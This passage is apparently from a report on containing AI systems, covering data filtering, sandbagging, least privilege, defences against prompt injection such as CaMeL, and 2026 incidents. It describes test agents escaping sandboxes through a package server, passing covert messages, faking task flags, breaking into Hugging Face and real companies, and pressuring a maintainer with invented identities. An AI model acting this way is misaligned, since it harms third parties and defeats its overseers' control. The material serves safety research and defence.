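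The filtered models could still read and use facts they had not learned when the prompt contained them. In another test, the team produced 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers. In the closed-book version, a model saw only the question. In the open-book version, the prompt also contained the summary, which gave the answer. The filtered models and the unfiltered model all did well on the open-book version.

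Circuit breaking did better on this test because it prevented models from using the biology even when the prompt included it. Combining circuit breaking with filtering gave the best protection across the attacks, but no model withstood an attack that used both retraining and an open-book prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can look up a dangerous fact could use it directly, so a model that repeats it adds little. This is reassuring about a chatbot used by a weapon maker who already has the papers, but less so about an agent with a web browser, which can find a fact and act on it without anybody else reading it.

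Filtering training data appears to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. Two other teams had removed toxic and harmful text, and some of their models became easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, while a tendency such as agreeing to harmful requests doesn't need precise knowledge and can develop despite filtering. If so, filtering would lower a system's competence without improving its goals. O'Brien's team also tried teaching models false biology, but this was no better than filtering and often raised the models' scores on the test.

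The experiment used small, text-only models that had not been trained as chatbots or agents. A more competent model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology that remained, and a better attack might have recovered more. Even so, the approach had gained expert support by July 2026, when the Singapore group judged careful filtering the safeguard hardest to remove from a released model. The group still listed durably removing knowledge after training as a research problem. It also warned that some models already outperformed PhD-level experts on tests of biological and chemical skills relevant to misuse, and that people could consistently get around those models' safeguards.

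### Checking that an ability is absent

A model that succeeds at a task in a test has the ability, but a model that fails may have it too. The testers may have worded the task badly or left out a tool the model needed. The model might also recognise the test and do worse than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic lists two such limitations in its report: its models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, and they might recognise tests more often than it expects.

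A short run of failures is also weak evidence that a model can't occasionally succeed. If a model fails all 38 attempts at a task, its chance of success on each attempt could still be as high as 7.6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, someone who made 50 attempts would have a 98% chance of at least one success.

METR tested Mythos 5 before release on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, but could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities and said it would need more hard tasks to do so. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved. It also misread subtle instructions and, in a more open-ended research task, chose poor measures of success. METR's conclusion about multi-week projects rested partly on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

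Developers have the same difficulty with their own tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers an Anthropic report from February 2026, found that models had already reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests. Anthropic therefore based its conclusion about their abilities mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) found that abilities useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

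Filtering the training data gives the developer evidence of a model's ignorance that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, because the developer knows what it tried to keep out. Retraining can test that ignorance further. If a short period of training brings out an ability, the model probably had most of it already. If many kinds of retraining fail, O'Brien and colleagues argue, the developer has much better grounds for thinking the ability is missing. Filtering and retraining tests are practical for a specific body of facts. For a broad ability, such as running a research project, nobody could remove all the relevant text, and retraining might teach the skill.

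### Low risk from limited ability

In its August report, Anthropic argued that there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning goals that conflict with what people intend. It claimed that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the skills needed to do harm without being noticed. It also argued that the models were very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment that affected their behaviour in general, and that its safeguards would probably prevent much of the potential harm.

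Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk in July had been low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and its training for good behaviour. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

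The review was relatively brief and used only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that it made no redactions and that none of their conclusions changed.

This supports the competence-and-resources view. Anthropic had sandboxes, monitoring and safety training, but outside reviewers thought that the models' lack of skill contributed more to safety than any of these safeguards. The safeguards may still have been useful, because the review compares reasons for believing that the risk was low, not how much harm each safeguard prevented. Measuring that would take an experiment.

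The finding is reassuring only for now, because Anthropic hadn't deliberately removed the missing skills. Its models just hadn't acquired them yet, and the company was training better models. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, made their models ignorant and then tested whether they stayed that way. It would be unwise to rely for years on skills a model merely hasn't acquired yet, and this protection is gone by the time a system is superintelligent.

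The case for relying on limited competence began to weaken in 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report, says that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the misalignment risk from "very low" in the previous report to "low". The company still rated the risk from automated AI research as low, but with less confidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive non-public data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra argues that it is hard to confidently put an upper limit on the risk, even over a period of months.

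### When the useful skill is the dangerous one

A developer would ideally remove harmful abilities and keep the rest, but the two often overlap. In *Bounded AI might be viable*, an early 2025 essay written at the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz describes when this is likely to be possible. The essay represents combinations of abilities as points in a space with one dimension for each ability. The "Goldilocks Zone of Capabilities" contains the combinations strong enough to deliver much of the benefit people hope for from superintelligence but not strong enough to cause a catastrophe. Mateusz conjectures that systems in this zone could safely deliver the main benefits.

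Suppose abilities are scored from 0 to 10. A drug-research system needs at least 7 in chemistry to be useful, and becomes dangerous when its chemistry and persuasion scores add up to more than 12. A system with 8 in chemistry and 2 in persuasion is both useful and safe. Now suppose a security system needs at least 7 in finding software flaws to be useful, but can cause a catastrophe at 6 or above. No score would make this system both useful and safe.

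Mateusz calls a field *high-risk* if the abilities that bring great benefits are hard to separate from those that could do unacceptable damage. Self-driving cars, medical research, psychotherapy and software for life-critical systems are examples. In such fields, the benefits tempt people to deploy highly capable systems and to be too optimistic about their safety.

The essay works through several systems and lists what each should and should not be able to do:

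| System | Abilities it needs | Abilities it should lack |
|---|---|---|
| Drug-research assistant | Understanding the literature, designing and running laboratory tests | Persuasion, and the computer skills to copy itself elsewhere |
| Computer assistant | General skill with computers | Skill at getting round its safeguards |
| Software engineer | Writing and testing software | Copying itself elsewhere, improving itself, planting security flaws |
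| Surgeon | Planning an operation within set constraints | Understanding the simulator well enough to break it |

Limiting competence is most promising for the drug-research assistant, since someone can be an excellent chemist and a poor liar. It is much harder for the software engineer. To repair a security flaw, a programmer has to understand how an attacker would use it, which is most of what someone needs to know to plant one. The computer assistant's useful and forbidden skills are largely the same skill at different levels, so the developer would have to keep the model's skill within a narrow range while customers kept asking for better performance.

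In computer security, the Singapore experts reported that new models had abruptly increased the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Defenders need to find these flaws to fix them, but an attacker could use the same list to break in. The group recommends, among other measures, faster repairs and tools that favour defenders, which would reduce the danger without removing the models' skill at finding flaws.

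Mateusz argues that the zone may still be within reach because AI abilities are uneven. OpenAI's o1 model could answer PhD-level questions but couldn't play noughts and crosses optimally, and AlphaFold brought large benefits to biology without being able to do anything else. o1 was an old model by late 2026, and its unevenness shows that a model can have some abilities without others, but not that a developer can choose which ones. AlphaFold is better evidence, though its makers could separate the problem it solves from almost everything else.

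The filtering experiment suggests that a useful zone is most likely to exist when harm requires precise facts that appear in few documents, because a developer can leave those documents out and keep most of the model's other abilities. Persuasion is harder to remove because examples of it appear throughout novels, advertisements and ordinary conversation. Hacking is also hard to remove, since a model can't learn to program well without learning how programs fail. Limits on competence therefore suit knowledge of biological weapons much better than they suit hacking or manipulation, the skills a system would be most likely to use to escape from a sandbox.

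Mateusz requires more than limited ability. A system counts as Bounded AI only if its known properties are enough to conclude that using it won't cause unacceptable damage. Developers have to ask how large its effects could be inside and outside its field, and whether people could interrupt those effects in time. The less certain developers are about the system's abilities, the more they need to be able to stop it. This rules out tasks with large dangers that people understand poorly, such as automating all of AI safety research, though a system might still do some parts of that research that people can check.

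These outside controls in turn depend on limited competence because, as the essay points out, monitoring and similar measures work only if the model cannot get around them. Limiting competence can therefore keep an interface limit working for longer, even if it would not keep people safe by itself.

When useful knowledge can't be separated from dangerous knowledge, a developer may still be able to limit who gets it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest filtering such knowledge out of a closed model and keeping it in a database that the model can consult only for trusted users. A vaccine researcher would get full answers, and a stranger using the same model would not. This works because filtered models can still use facts that someone supplies, which also weakens filtering as a defence. The protection depends on who can open the database, so a stolen login could give the stranger everything the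 developer had left out.

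## Credentials, network access and money

An AI system's requests have an effect only if other machines or people act on them. Three resources strongly affect whether they do: credentials, egress (the ability to send data out of the machine the system runs on) and money. A database, for example, accepts a login from whoever presents it, even if it was stolen.

### From a request to an effect

An AI agent can easily write a request to rent a server, but it also needs outbound network access to send the request to the rental company, a credential that links the request to a customer account, and someone to pay for the server. An agent that lacks any of the three can't rent the server, however well it writes the request.

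Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, describe two ways for a computer to control access to a file. It can check a user's identity against a list of people allowed to use the file, or it can admit anyone who holds an unforgeable ticket. They call such a ticket a "capability", a term that here doesn't refer to an AI system's skill. Many of the access tokens that agents use today work much like tickets, so the receiving system can't distinguish an employee's request from one sent by an agent with a copied token.

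An agent can also use some credentials to get more credentials. Stix and colleagues point out that an agent able to create cloud accounts and manage credentials could give itself computing power or raise its own level of access.

A network connection for reading web pages can also carry information out, because every request sends an address to the server. An agent could request a page whose address ends in a customer's card number, and the website's owner would find the number in the server's records. To prevent this, an operator has to restrict which sites the agent can reach, not just forbid uploads.

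Money can replace the other resources. At $3 an hour for a processor, $600 buys 200 hours of computing. At $20 an hour for a freelancer, it buys 30 hours of work from someone who can make phone calls, sign for parcels and open accounts. The freelancer may also have a skill that the model lacks, so a spending limit restricts both the actions and the skills available to the system.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

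Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of *least privilege*, a standard rule in computer security, gives every program and user only the access their task needs. A program that can read only one folder can't leak the contents of another, whether it fails by accident or an attacker takes it over.

Many agents have far more access than their tasks require. Sidik and Rokach (2026) found in *Beyond Static Sandboxing* that OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running personal AI agents, offered at least 15 tools in every session, including a command shell, even though summarising a document took only one. Their system, AgentWarden, shows the agent only the tools that suit its type of task and blocks dangerous calls.

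Sidik and Rokach tested AgentWarden on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks in which the agent comes across hostile instructions in e-mails, files and other material (*indirect prompt injection*). AgentWarden barely reduced the share of successful attacks, from 90.3% to 88.9%, and in the banking tasks the share stayed at 92.4%. AgentWarden controlled which tools the agent called, but the attacks worked through what the tools returned, and an agent that needs a payment tool for its real task can use the same tool to pay an attacker.

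*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an early case of this problem at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging notes. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the company gave it permission to write to any file there. That directory also held the billing records. One customer named the billing file for the debugging notes, and the compiler overwrote the company's bills.

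Neither the customer nor the compiler had broken a rule of the operating system. The compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and the company, and no way to indicate which it was using. Hardy considered making the compiler check file names, but some people had a legitimate reason to write to that directory, and it contained other sensitive files. The company kept patching its rules for opening files until one version needed fourteen "ands" and "ors".

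Least privilege would have protected the billing file, because the compiler needed to write to only one file in the directory. But a customer could still have named the statistics file, and the compiler would have destroyed that instead. In Hardy's solution, the company gives the compiler a ticket for the statistics file, the customer gives it a ticket for the output file, and the compiler uses each for its own purpose. A customer without a ticket for the billing file can't make the compiler write there. The "cat" command in Miller and Shapiro's example works the same way.

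A language model is much easier to confuse than a compiler. Tymshare's compiler took a file name from the customer, but it didn't treat the customer's data as instructions. A model receives its user's instructions and a stranger's e-mail in the same form, and it may use its user's authority to act on either one.

### Starting with the surroundings

Stix and colleagues base their framework for preventing a loss of control on three factors external to the AI system: its deployment context, affordances and permissions.

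A system's *deployment context* is what it is used for and the setting it works in. An army might use one AI system to transcribe archived documents and another to help select targets. Both work in a military setting, but a fault in the second could kill people before anyone had time to respond. Stix and colleagues also count critical infrastructure and AI research among the high-stakes settings. They would rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.

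For each affordance, they want the operator to ask whether the task needs it and what else the system could do with it. The operator then restricts its permissions as far as the task allows and considers how much human oversight each permission removes. For example, a system allowed to run any code can act without its user knowing what code it is running.

Operators who limit an AI system's actions start with its credentials, network access and money because they can, for example, disconnect a machine from the internet without first settling which capabilities and propensities a system would need to escape human control, or how much of each would be dangerous. Experts disagree on both questions. They also disagree about what those capabilities consist of, such as whether the system would have to copy itself, and don't know how several would combine. Companies have set thresholds, but have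 based them on different measures. One of Anthropic's was whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, while one of Google DeepMind's was based on how much AI had sped up AI development.

However, the operator has to consider every action that an affordance could enable, which can require judging the system's competence. Listing these actions is feasible for a tool that looks up an account balance. With a command line, the possible actions depend on how skilled the system is, which the framework was meant to let the operator ignore.

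Stix and colleagues also warn that advanced systems may manipulate poorly informed people into granting more affordances and permissions. A sensible precaution is to give the authority to widen a system's access to someone who doesn't talk to it all day.

### Checking authority outside the model

Developers have tried to solve the confused model problem by training models to refuse suspicious instructions. Li and Zhao (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that this can't work well because the model lacks the information it needs.

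In one of Li and Zhao's examples, an agent has a tool for deleting user accounts. It retrieves a document containing an instruction to demonstrate the tool by removing user 7731 as part of a quality test. The original model refused. A version with extra training against injected instructions deleted the account, and it complied in 78% of such attacks. Li and Zhao explain that this version had learned to react to suspicious wording, which the request did not contain.

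Li and Zhao compare harmful text with harmful actions. A recipe for poison is dangerous whoever asks for it, so a model can learn to recognise one from examples. A command to delete user 7731 looks the same whether it came from the account's owner or a thief. The action is acceptable only if it stays within the authority the user granted, but the command doesn't show what that authority is or where the instruction came from. Li and Zhao conclude that a program outside the model, which knows what the user granted, has to check each action before it takes effect.

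The point holds for a check that looks only at the command, but a model reads much more than that. A developer can state in the instructions what the model is permitted to do. In *Subjects, Not Authors*, listing the permitted tools considerably reduced unauthorised calls but did not eliminate them. Training can evidently help too. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested models without any outside defence. Of 949 attacks, 36.1% succeeded against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. Li and Zhao's claim that training cannot make a model's actions safe is therefore too strong.

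Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the zero may only reflect the attacks in their test. Muruaga's *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a competition in which people made 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models. Some attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. At the lowest rate, an attacker who sent 1,000 such messages would expect five successes. Better training lowers the rate, while a sound check outside the model can stop an unauthorised action even when an attack has led the model to attempt it.

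Models also use too much authority even when nobody is attacking them. In an earlier study that Li and Zhao cite, agents kept to the least privilege they needed throughout in fewer than 15% of requests. A tool that searches one folder requires the folder's name, while a tool that searches the whole account may require nothing, so the broader tool is easier to call. An outside check could block the broader search, but someone must first state which folder the user meant. Li and Zhao list specifying authority for open-ended tasks as an unsolved problem.

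### How CaMeL separates plans from data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2025, is one of the best-known systems that enforce such checks outside the model. The name stands for "capabilities for machine learning", where a capability, as in computer security, is a kind of ticket that grants permission. CaMeL builds on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide the work between two models. Willison later praised a similar rule from a paper on agent design, under which untrusted text that an agent has read must not be able to trigger consequential actions.

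In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who wants an agent to find Bob's address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting.

1. A *privileged* model reads the user's request and writes a short program. The program reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends him the message. This model never sees what people wrote in the channel.
2. An interpreter, a piece of ordinary software, runs the program. To extract the address, it passes the channel's text to a *quarantined* model, which has no tools and can only return an answer.
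3. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code examines the tool, the values and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

If someone posts an instruction in the channel to delete the user's files, the quarantined model may be fooled, but it can only return a wrong value, and the program has no step that deletes files. The attacker could still make the model return their own address in place of Bob's. The labels address this because a policy can use them to block private information from being sent to an address that came from an untrusted message.

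The separation works well against attacks but makes agents less useful. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models on industrial tasks that a coordinating agent distributes among specialised agents. It lowered the task completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. In their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, it cut the rate of successful attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%.

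The researchers ran CaMeL without any policies, so the drop in performance came from the separation. The privileged model must write its program before it sees any results, so it can't change its approach when a file contains something unexpected. The researchers also had to add descriptions of each tool's output format. Stronger models were better at planning ahead, so the drop may shrink as models improve.

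Other tests also found that CaMeL protects well but completes few tasks or uses many tokens. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. *AgentSys* (2026) reports nearly the same completion rate with GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model. In *CapLite* (2026), which covered 15 models, 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, and CaMeL used 93,700 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 for an agent with no defence. All three papers propose competing defences, so their authors had little reason to tune CaMeL for the best results. But *AutoDojo* (2026), which introduces a test, not a defence, also found that CaMeL was the most effective defence overall and that it reduced task completion the most for four of five models.

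### Is withholding a credential a limit on actions?

Both sides can count withholding a credential as an example of their approach. A supporter of the competence-and-resources view can argue that withholding a payment password removes a resource without changing the agent's list of actions. A supporter of the bounded-interface view can answer that an agent without the password can't pay anyone, so it has lost an action.

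They use "action" in different ways. After the bank cancels the password, the agent can still send a payment request, but it can no longer get an invoice paid. It has therefore lost an action only if "action" means the result rather than what the agent sends. In the earlier notation, cancelling the password shrinks R by changing E and leaves A unchanged.

A more useful distinction is between what an operator offers the model and what outside systems accept. The next table shows how the two combine for an agent that might make a payment.

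| What the agent is offered | The bank accepts its request | The bank refuses its request |
|---|---|---|
| A payment tool | It can pay | It gets an error message |
| No payment tool, but a command line with a connection to the bank | It can pay if it can write its own payment program | It gets an error message |
| Only a tool for reading invoices | It has no way to send a request | It has no way to send a request |

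An agent that loses its payment tool but keeps a command line, a network connection and a valid password can still pay if it is competent enough to write its own payment program. Cancelling the password prevents it from paying, however well it writes such programs.

The two kinds of limit performed differently in experiments on prompt injection. *NOMOS* (2026) tested a filter that decides before each task which tools the agent will need and removes the others. The filter let 11.8% of attacks through and reduced completion of ordinary tasks from 79.2% to 58.3%, because it sometimes removed tools that the task required. *NOMOS* proposes a different system, which checks each tool call against rules derived from a written policy. This system reduced task completion by 8.3 points, and the paper recommends it for operators who can't tolerate any successful injection.

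Muruaga tested what happens when an attacker completely controls a model. The experiment inserted the attacker's tool call immediately after the agent's first legitimate call, rather than trying to fool the model into making it, in 609 combinations of task and attack. Without a defence, 75% to 100% of the attempts to steal data or money succeeded, depending on the type of task, but none succeeded when an outside program checked every call. This kind of limit doesn't depend on the model's goals, because the program refuses the call whatever led the model to make it.

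Even a limit on the options a model is offered needs something outside the model to enforce it. The low-bandwidth oracle, which chooses from a short list of answers, is held to that list only if the system receiving its output accepts nothing else. An interface that works therefore also limits what the first system to receive the model's output will accept. If that system accepts code, it lets through almost any request the agent can write, and a later system has to refuse the request instead. A bank can refuse a payment however the agent produced the request, but the operator needs a similar barrier around everything else of value.

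The coding agents that rebuilt their deleted tools show that removing tools from a list achieves little when the machine will run any code, but not that a bank's refusal is useless. Some limits also work without withholding resources. The furniture maker's payment program, for example, uses the bank credential every day and still protects most of the money. The competence-and-resources view is therefore right about lists that nothing outside the model enforces, and the bounded-interface view is right about narrow programs that stand between a model and something valuable.

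The two sides can still disagree about whether a very competent system could get other systems to accept requests they should refuse. It might exploit a flaw in their software or deceive the person who approves requests. It might also cause harm through requests that are each proper on their own.

### Permissions that are safe only apart

If one agent can read customer records but can't contact anyone outside the company, and another can send e-mail but can't read the records, neither can leak the records alone. They can leak them together if the first agent passes the records to the second.

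Spera (2026) turns this into a theorem in *Safety is Non-Compositional*. Let u₁ be the ability to read the records, u₂ the ability to send messages out, and f the forbidden leak. The only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together make f possible. The sets {u₁} and {u₂} are each safe because neither ability leads to anything alone, but their union is unsafe because it leads to f. If every rule required only a single ability, combining safe sets would always give a safe set.

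Spera acknowledges that security researchers have known about such combinations for decades. The paper adds a formal method for finding them, on which Spera's company has a provisional patent. Of 900 recorded runs of agents that used several tools, 42.6% contained a step that needed more than one ability at once. This shows that such dependencies are common in ordinary work, though not that they are usually dangerous.

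An operator who applies least privilege to each tool separately can miss harmful combinations of permissions, such as reading a database and sending email, because the task may need both. Checking each request on its own misses them too, because each request is legitimate and the harm comes from carrying out one after the other.

Muruaga's program runs outside the agent and keeps a history of what the agent has done in a session. Once the agent has read a confidential document, the program blocks it from sending messages outside the company. On InjecAgent, a set of simulated attacks, the program stopped all 544 attempts to steal data. When Muruaga removed one forbidden pair of actions from the rules, 39.9% of the attempts succeeded.

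The list of rules can be short. The test had nine types of action, and only eight of the 36 possible pairs needed a rule, though someone has to identify those eight. An agent could read a document, copy it into a new file and send that file to a colleague without breaking any of the pair rules, so Muruaga had to add a rule against that three-step sequence. An agent that reads the document in one session and sends it in the next still evades the rules, because the history resets with each session.

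A history of action types can't catch a single harmful action that looks like part of the job, such as an expected payment sent to the wrong person. In a separate group of InjecAgent attacks aimed at direct harm, 60.4% still succeeded. The program also stopped some legitimate work. On AgentDojo, the agents' task completion rate was 8.6 percentage points lower when a simulated person could approve sensitive actions, and 13.9 points lower when the program refused them all.

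Combining agents can also defeat a protection that each of them has. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a group of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinator received the user's request, a second agent searched a database and a third sent messages. The user asked the group to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. An attacker had planted a note in the database with an instruction to send the data to an outside address as well.

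The coordinator and the database agent followed their original plans, but the coordinator pasted the summary, including the planted note, into its instructions to the third agent. That agent treated everything from the coordinator as a trusted request, so it sent the applicants' details to both Julie and the attacker, even though CaMeL had worked as designed in all three agents.

The researchers fixed this by giving the agents separate channels for instructions and data, with software that keeps tool output out of the instruction channel. This stopped the few attacks that had succeeded against CaMeL in their tests. It lowered task completion by a further 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

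Nikolaou and colleagues check an agent's whole plan before it takes the first step. If a company's rules require approval before anyone disconnects a computer from its network, their software examines every path through the plan and rejects the plan if any path disconnects a computer without approval. The planning model then gets a description of the fault and tries again. This can catch a dangerous sequence, but only if someone has written a rule against it.

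### Systems that gain more resources

Permissions can also change while a system is running. An operator can list all the passwords and money an agent has, but the agent may later earn, find or receive more. The definition of reachable outcomes already allows for this, but an operator who counts only what the agent starts with will probably underestimate which outcomes are reachable.

To limit how much an agent can spend, the operator has to control its income as well as its opening balance. An agent that starts with $100, earns 5% a week and can spend what it earns will have about $1,260 after a year. If its earnings go into an account it can't use, it will never have more than $100 to spend.

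An agent may also find credentials that somebody left in a file, and accessible credentials played a part in some of the 2026 breaches of test environments. A company can search its own machines for forgotten passwords and cancel them, but a more competent agent will find more of them before that happens. This supports the competence-and-resources view, because greater competence gives a system access to more resources even if nobody grants them.

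People may also hand over resources deliberately. Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability", in which a system has the skill to cause a loss of control if something goes wrong, and either has the access it would need or could get it by itself. Society could reach this state because people keep widening access for profit or military advantage, or because a system gets around its limits. Either bad goals or an ordinary malfunction could then trigger the loss of control, so giving systems good goals would not remove the danger.

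Stix and colleagues expect most paths from this state to end in a loss of control eventually, because nobody can guarantee that a system will never malfunction. Even a 1% chance each year becomes a 39% chance over 50 years. But they give no estimate of the yearly risk, and the total depends heavily on whether people keep reducing that risk. They recommend monitoring, limits on what systems can affect, and emergency plans to stop a malfunction from growing into a catastrophe.

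Software can close some of these routes. In Muruaga's design, a signed record fixes the permissions and budgets at the start of a session, and the model's output can't change it. An agent that passes work to another agent can't give it more authority than it has itself. An agent could still persuade someone to approve a larger budget for the next session, so the protection depends on who can sign and what they know.

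An operator can set the rules for its own database, but an agent with an open internet connection can also contact millions of servers whose owners set their own rules. Some of those servers will accept anyone with a working payment card or a password that leaked years ago. Restricting outbound connections is the operator's main protection against requests to systems it doesn't control. Without an outbound connection, an agent that had a leaked password and $1,000 in an online account couldn't use either unless someone passed its requests on.

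## What the 2026 breaches of test environments show

In 2026, AI agents under test broke into outside companies' systems, or tried to. Most cases came from tests of how well a model can attack computers. The testers gave the agents command lines and switched off the filters that normally block hacking, because they wanted to measure the models' full skill.

These cases are the best evidence so far of how well limits hold against highly competent systems in practice, but they don't all count equally in the dispute. If a limit wasn't in force when the agent crossed it, the breach is no evidence of how well that limit works.

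### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a secret text called a flag. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, with no direct internet connection and no approved way to contact the other agents. To install software, it could request packages from a server inside OpenAI's research network, and the server obtained them from outside.

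Agents got past these limits while they were in force. OpenAI reports that, starting on 8 July, agents reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the package server. One agent took control of the machine that ran its sandbox and tried to connect directly. The network controls blocked the connection, but the agent then got out through the server too. The server was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler at Tymshare, because it used its own permission to access the internet on behalf of agents that had none.

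On 10 July, an agent found 14 working user credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in a public dataset. Over the next three days, agents used exposed credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to run commands on 41 of its servers and download four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code on one server to having administrator access on several groups of machines.

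METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), to which a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research contributed, describes how the agents behaved during the attack. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by leaving them on the package server, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had set up the server to deliver software, so in Lampson's terms the agents had found a covert channel. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they left most of the reading to AI agents that also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. They warn that these agents were often unreliable.

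The messages made the barrier much easier to get past, because each agent could use what the others had discovered. Suppose 20,000 agents try independently to find a way out, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 86%, and if that agent can tell the others how it did so, all of them can get out.

Many of the agents had tasks they could not solve. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages came from that group. According to METR, agents worked out within hours how to calculate their flags without doing the tasks. Their written reasoning shows they expected a scoring program to read their transcripts and reject such answers, and most joined the attack to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so an agent could have got full marks by submitting the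 calculated flag.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. Agents in training had been leaving one another notes on the package server since May, and by 26 May some had used the server to reach the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert that was traced to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. After the server failed on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt it and fixed the flaws it had found. The new server came online on 6 July, and less than two days later agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.

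A large share of the attacking agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own tests until 20 July, after a new alert on 19 July, and then blocked the evaluation.

### Tests with an open connection

In the four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September, a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open, although the instructions stated that there was no access. The agents therefore did not have to defeat a network barrier. One outside company had built all four tests. Anthropic had described three of the incidents on 30 July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. That review missed some other runs with internet access, including the one in which the fourth incident occurred.

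- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a credential leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
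- An internal research model broke into the accounts of unrelated third parties, then stopped when it concluded that they were real.
- In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Anthropic changed its judgement of the models' goals between the two reports. In July it thought the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later showed each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation to separate copies of Mythos 5, which classed 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly done so for only 1% of its actions. Anthropic concluded that the models were misaligned in that they interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on and pursued the task recklessly. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and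 no attempt at concealment.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately left the internet connection open so that its agents could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of these runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs, and the five remaining models took none in 44 runs.

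In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to press the maintainer to approve it. Armstrong and Yudkowsky feared something similar, that an AI system would try to talk a human gatekeeper into letting something through. The maintainer refused, but AISI writes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people paying attention. AISI discovered the problem through an alert about unusual data transfers, and staff stopped every run within an hour.

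The fourth set of events extends beyond hacking tests. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a police website in Philadelphia.

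### Which limits failed

| | Hugging Face attack | Anthropic's four incidents | AISI's tests | Anthropic's October cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended limit | No direct internet access, no contact between agents | No internet access | A sandbox around the agents, with internet access allowed | Restrictions on what the model could do in a task |
| Was it in force? | Yes, and agents defeated it | No, because of a misconfiguration | Yes, and no agent tried to break out | In most cases, and the model worked around it |
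| Resources beyond it | Exposed credentials, outside computers, Hugging Face's systems | Public websites, leaked credentials, poorly protected systems | A code-sharing site and the people who use it | Public websites, including government ones |
| Competence needed | Finding unknown flaws and coordinating many agents | From simple break-ins to a plan lasting many hours | Writing malicious code and inventing identities | Sometimes very little |
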